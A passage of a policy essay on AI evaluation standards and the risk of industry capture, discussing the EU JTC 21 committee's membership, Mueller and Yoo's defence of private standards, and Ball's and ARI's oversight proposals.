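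Abdu and Jacobs think this hides several things. Somebody has to choose which harms count and which languages or groups to test, and those choices are political even when the result is a number. Companies can pick the tests that suit them, because many exist and nobody agrees on which are appropriate. A company that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation also starts to look like an expert on that subject. And a test may not measure what its name suggests. For example, GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but that doesn't mean it can practice law.

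Abdu and Jacobs's point applies to courts because the appeals courts in the DNA cases counted SWGDAM's guidelines as standards under *Daubert*. A developer's expert could likewise present the company's own benchmark as an industry standard, and a judge who has read their paper would ask who agreed to it.

The essay is less convincing about motives. It quotes Senate testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with airplanes and cars, and treats this as a case for delaying regulation. But in the quoted passage Amodei asks for research funding so that an auditing regime will work, which a supporter of regulation could also want. The examples also mostly predate the evaluator agreements of late 2026. Transluce is not evaluating its own product, although OpenAI controls what it can see.

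As a remedy, Abdu and Jacobs propose that policymakers make sure standards come before evaluations, and that people representing a range of interests, above all the public's, help write both. They accept that this would not remove the politics. Cotra would put the evidence first, since nobody yet knows what a good standard for loss of control would require. Cotra is probably right about pass marks, because a committee that set one today would be guessing, and courts might defer to the guess for years.

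Guidance can be useful before the science is complete. NFPA 921, which preceded much of the fire research, told investigators to admit when they could not determine a fire's cause. A commentary on AI could similarly tell developers to admit when their tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

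## Who would write the AI guidance, and the risk of capture by leading developers

A commentary calling for AI developers to disclose what their tests cannot rule out would constrain the companies whose staff know most about those tests. Some of those staff would almost certainly help draft it. Their involvement would amount to capture only if the companies controlled the text and it served their interests. But leading developers could influence the text in several ways, some of which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

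### How developers could shape the text

The leading developers control the unreleased models and the records of past tests, and they employ many of the specialists. Outside drafters usually need a company's permission to check whether a test works on the newest models. High salaries add to the shortage of outside experts. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) cites pay of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs.

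A company can also supply the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in European standards work, explains how in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. He says a committee often starts with an empty page and asks for contributions, and companies offer their internal policies. To show that developers controlled a text in this way, an investigator would compare successive drafts with the companies' policies and check whether the drafters ever saw test results that the companies had not chosen to give them.

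Developers could also write a standard around tests that their models already pass. Suppose the leading companies usually give a model 300 attempts at a simulated attack. As in the hospital example, if all 300 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. If 3,000 attempts all failed, that limit would fall to about 0.1 percent, but the longer test is also more likely to turn up a success. If a committee of the companies' employees chose 300, the number alone would not show whether they were protecting their employers or had decided that the longer test was not worth ten times the cost. Better evidence of capture would be that the committee dropped a harder test after learning that one of those companies' models had failed it.

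Even sound procedures can protect large companies from smaller competitors if they are expensive. If a required evaluation cost $2 million per model, evaluating one model would take a fifth of annual revenue for a startup with $10 million, but only 0.004% for a company with $50 billion. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a large firm may push for a standard that raises its smaller rivals' costs. Strong evidence of this would be that large companies had blocked a cheaper test that worked equally well. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organizations in Europe about how companies, especially startups and smaller firms, are dealing with the planned AI standards. Such interviews can show which requirements hurt small companies, but they seldom show whether a competitor pushed for those requirements for that reason.

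Once courts cite a document, it can also turn common practice into the most that developers do. A developer that does more than the document recommends may get little legal credit for it, and any lapse from its own stricter policy could count against it in court. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to require more precautions than an industry usually takes, but a judge who defers to the document for lack of expertise is unlikely to do so. Signs of this problem would be developers abandoning precautions that the document left out, or judges refusing to let juries hear about such precautions.

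### Who sits on the European committee

The most detailed figures on who drafts AI standards come from Europe. JTC 21, a joint committee of the private standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. The two bodies do not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct one. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other posts clearly described as involved, plus a few from sources such as conference profiles.

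Of the 143 people identified, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities or think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

The sample is incomplete because the researchers could not confirm the membership of all the experts taking part, who number more than 200 according to the European Commission. The true corporate share may be lower than the sample suggests, since consultants can win clients by mentioning the work online, while civil servants gain little from doing so. The researchers, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises the work.

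The count also only weakly supports the article's subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives, or about 13 people, worked for American companies, about as many as came from civil society. The article names employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The interviews are more persuasive than the numbers. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and a company with offices in several countries can join the body in each. One expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If so, a few full-time specialists could have more influence than a majority of the listed members. These accounts are anonymous,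 and a campaign group chose which to print. Some national bodies publish membership lists, which are easier to check. Industry makes up more than half of the French and British AI committees, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society.

The European Commission described JTC 21's membership very differently in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The reply gives no response rate or breakdown, and the independents could include consultants with industry clients. The full results are on a platform that the public cannot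 access.

Even the Commission cannot easily tell who employs the experts, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each one. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points to transparency as a principle in the standards bodies' code of conduct. But the same code generally forbids participants to reveal who else took part, or whom they represent, when they pass on information from a meeting.

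Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, explains that the EU's highest court has recognized an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but has not decided whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants. The case record on the European Commission (2026) shows that the Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November without finding maladministration. She still called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

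Membership figures do not show whether the result served the companies, which lost the best-documented dispute. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing management standard, to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management. A Microsoft employee was the editor of both that standard and the European version. Other experts objected that the standard covers an organization's processes, while the act regulates products. They also objected to the international definition of risk, which could have let a company weigh harm to people against its own profit.

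JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for the act. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the companies wanted the delay, but nobody offered proof.

### Evidence from the United States

American research on industry influence is more about AI policy in general than about the drafting of guidance. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The study reports expert opinion and does not measure whether any rule changed. The finding on academic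 research matters most here because a drafting committee would probably look to universities for independent members.

The Frontier Model Forum, which already publishes technical reports on testing, is openly an industry body. Amazon and Meta have joined its four founding companies, and the members fund it. Its reports may be sound, and developers already control the forum, so they do not need to capture it. The risk is that a lawyer presents one of these reports as the consensus of the whole field and the judge does not ask who belongs to the forum.

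### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo think that private standards are the best realistic way to govern AI, and that critics compare them with an ideal no government could achieve. Large companies also dominate public comment on agency rules and lobby in every state legislature, so moving the drafting to a government office would not remove their advantage in money and staff. Developers' employees have seen how models fail and which safeguards work, and they hear about new methods before regulators do.

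A committee that excluded the leading developers could easily write guidance that nobody can use. Mueller and Yoo give the example of the contest over internet standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Many governments backed an elaborate architecture that its designers had planned in advance, but it lost to protocols that engineers had approved only after seeing them work.

This is a strong argument for including developers, especially while outsiders need their permission to test the newest models. But knowing how to run a test does not qualify anyone to decide how much danger the public should accept. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) argues that standards should set acceptable levels of risk by comparing an AI system with what would happen without it, instead of aiming for zero risk. The comparison is sensible, but somebody has to choose the alternative,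 and a developer gains by choosing a bad one because its own system then looks safer.

Mueller and Yoo also expect companies to check one another, because chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build apps on other firms' models want different things. They are probably right on some questions. For example, an app company that could be sued over a faulty model has good reason to demand the model's test results. But the leading developers have much the same interest in limiting what outside evaluators may publish, and a chipmaker has little reason to oppose them. Where interests conflict, the resulting text may be vague, as Schwartz and Scott's model predicts.

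Mueller and Yoo also argue that developers will not simply move to a more lenient committee, because the public would punish them for rejecting a stricter standard. Few people will compare two technical documents on AI testing, but a plaintiff's lawyer would, and could show the stricter one to a jury. Mueller and Yoo expect courts to treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence.

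Mueller and Yoo's most useful proposal is to require consensus within each group on a committee separately. Otherwise, if civil society groups made up 15 percent of the committee and most of them objected, the committee could still declare consensus after a genuine effort to meet their objections. The proposal would stop developers from outvoting everyone else, but it would also give developers a veto.

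Mueller and Yoo's main example of balanced private governance is ICANN, which manages internet domain names and divides its policymaking bodies by type of stakeholder. They concede that people often complain about the influence of the companies that run and sell domain names. ICANN's survival shows that such an arrangement can last, but not that it is fair.

### Two proposals for AI

Two American proposals would give private organizations an official role in overseeing AI developers. They differ mainly on who writes the standards and whether following them protects a company from lawsuits. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let private bodies write the standards. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would leave that to the federal government.

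| | Ball | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | Competing private bodies that a government commission licenses | A federal regulator, with input from developers and independent researchers |
| Which developers it covers | Those that opt in | All that pass thresholds for computing power and spending |
| Who checks compliance | The private body, once a year | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private verifiers |
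| Effect on injury suits | Protection from claims over misuse by others | No protection |

Ball's private bodies would compete for developers' business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's license, and every developer it had certified would then lose its legal protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a body known for being lax. The threat is weaker if all the leading developers choose the same body, because officials would probably hesitate to strip most of the industry of protection at once.

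The legal protection also makes capture matter more. In the hypothetical hospital attack, the patient could not recover damages from a certified developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. No jury could decide that the whole industry had been testing too little. Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also fears that judges and juries with no particular expertise would otherwise write the first real standards for AI.

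He offers milder versions, in which the protection would end above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million, or become a presumption of reasonable care that a victim may rebut with evidence. The presumption seems much safer, because a court could still examine a standard that developers had written to suit themselves.

Ball expects the private bodies to hire from the industry and suggests limits, such as requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies or barring people who recently worked at those companies from the board. He also discloses in a footnote that Jack Clark, who co-wrote a paper that inspired much of the plan, co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the plan would cover. A legislator would want to know about this connection, although it does not make the idea wrong.

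ARI's plan is based on the principle that "input is different from authorship". Developers would publish their safety frameworks, and the regulator would regularly review the minimum requirements. The regulator could require more than any company currently does, and each new version of the requirements would have to protect the public at least as well as the last. The plan covers only developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so small startups would not bear its costs.

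At first, government examiners would do all the checking. If enough qualified private verifiers emerged, a developer would choose one to work alongside the government in each area of risk. In the last phase, a developer would have two private verifiers, one it chose and one the government assigned. Their fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. The verifiers could check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough.

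The plan depends on the regulator having enough experts and staying independent, and Mueller and Yoo are right that industries capture regulators too. Another weakness is that a safeguard one developer demonstrates can become mandatory for all of them in the next cycle, so a developer might keep quiet about a good but costly safeguard, or promote one that its rivals would struggle to adopt.

A group of academics has suggested a comparable change in Europe, a "twin track" approach that would let the Commission preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*).

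### Which safeguards have a record

Limits on funding, such as Sedona's sponsorship cap, have had modest success because they don't restrict who drafts the guidance. ARI would cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer, which nobody has tried for AI verification. Such a cap could be hard to meet in so small an industry. If a verifier has only four clients, at least one must supply 25 percent or more of its fees, so it could not meet a lower cap. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, so it would be loosest when there are the fewest clients.

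Reserved seats for affected groups have been tried for longer, with mixed results. The EU pays organizations representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses to take part in standards work across all industries, including AI. According to the Commission, the average annual grants for this work range from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to €1.65 million for the small-business group. The small-business group leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, and consumer experts attend all the working groups. But none of these organizations can vote on the final drafts, and the environmental group mostly just follows the AI work. One nonprofit's expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents.

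Tight schedules can make such seats less useful. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 adopted strict time limits for resolving comments. The limits should reduce delay, but Mueller and Yoo warn that short deadlines tend to exclude groups without full-time staff. An AI commentary could reserve seats for organizations that would bear the losses and can afford experts, such as insurers and hospital chains. Insurers would have a financial reason to want demanding AI tests, as some companies did with NFPA 921.

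Published dissents are largely untested in guidance of this kind. Sedona's first drafters considered separate position papers but chose a single text. A judge who reads a consensus document cannot tell which sentences the drafters fought over. A short dissent from the evaluators or the victims' lawyers would show the judge which parts to examine more closely. But it would also give opposing lawyers something to quote, and drafters who can dissent may try less hard to compromise. A dissent would still be justified where a vague compromise would help nobody, such as on how many attempts a test needs.

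Disclosure of interests has a better record, though mostly as a way to detect bias. Sedona's attendance lists revealed the corporate tilt of its early drafting group but did not correct it. JTC 21 has no such lists, which makes bias there harder to detect. The Commission argues that applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee would exclude AI providers and their expertise. This is a reasonable objection to banning people with a conflict, but it does not justify hiding whom they work for. Consultants should also have to name the clients they represent, because the label "consultant" reveals very little.

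Expiry dates would force drafters to reconsider a text before it became badly outdated. NFPA 921 has long had regular revisions, but each edition stays in place until a new one is ready. Guidance that lapses automatically is untested, and developers who disliked a demanding text could block its renewal, leaving no guidance at all. ARI's entire plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which gives opponents the same opportunity.

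Judges can also ask who wrote a document before they rely on it, which requires no new law. The Wisconsin court in *Fayerweather v. Menard* did something similar, but the practice is far from routine. A judge could ask the party citing an AI commentary who paid for it and which drafters worked for developers. The other side could then point to a stricter test that the committee rejected. Both depend on the drafters having kept and published records of their funding, their employers and the tests they rejected.
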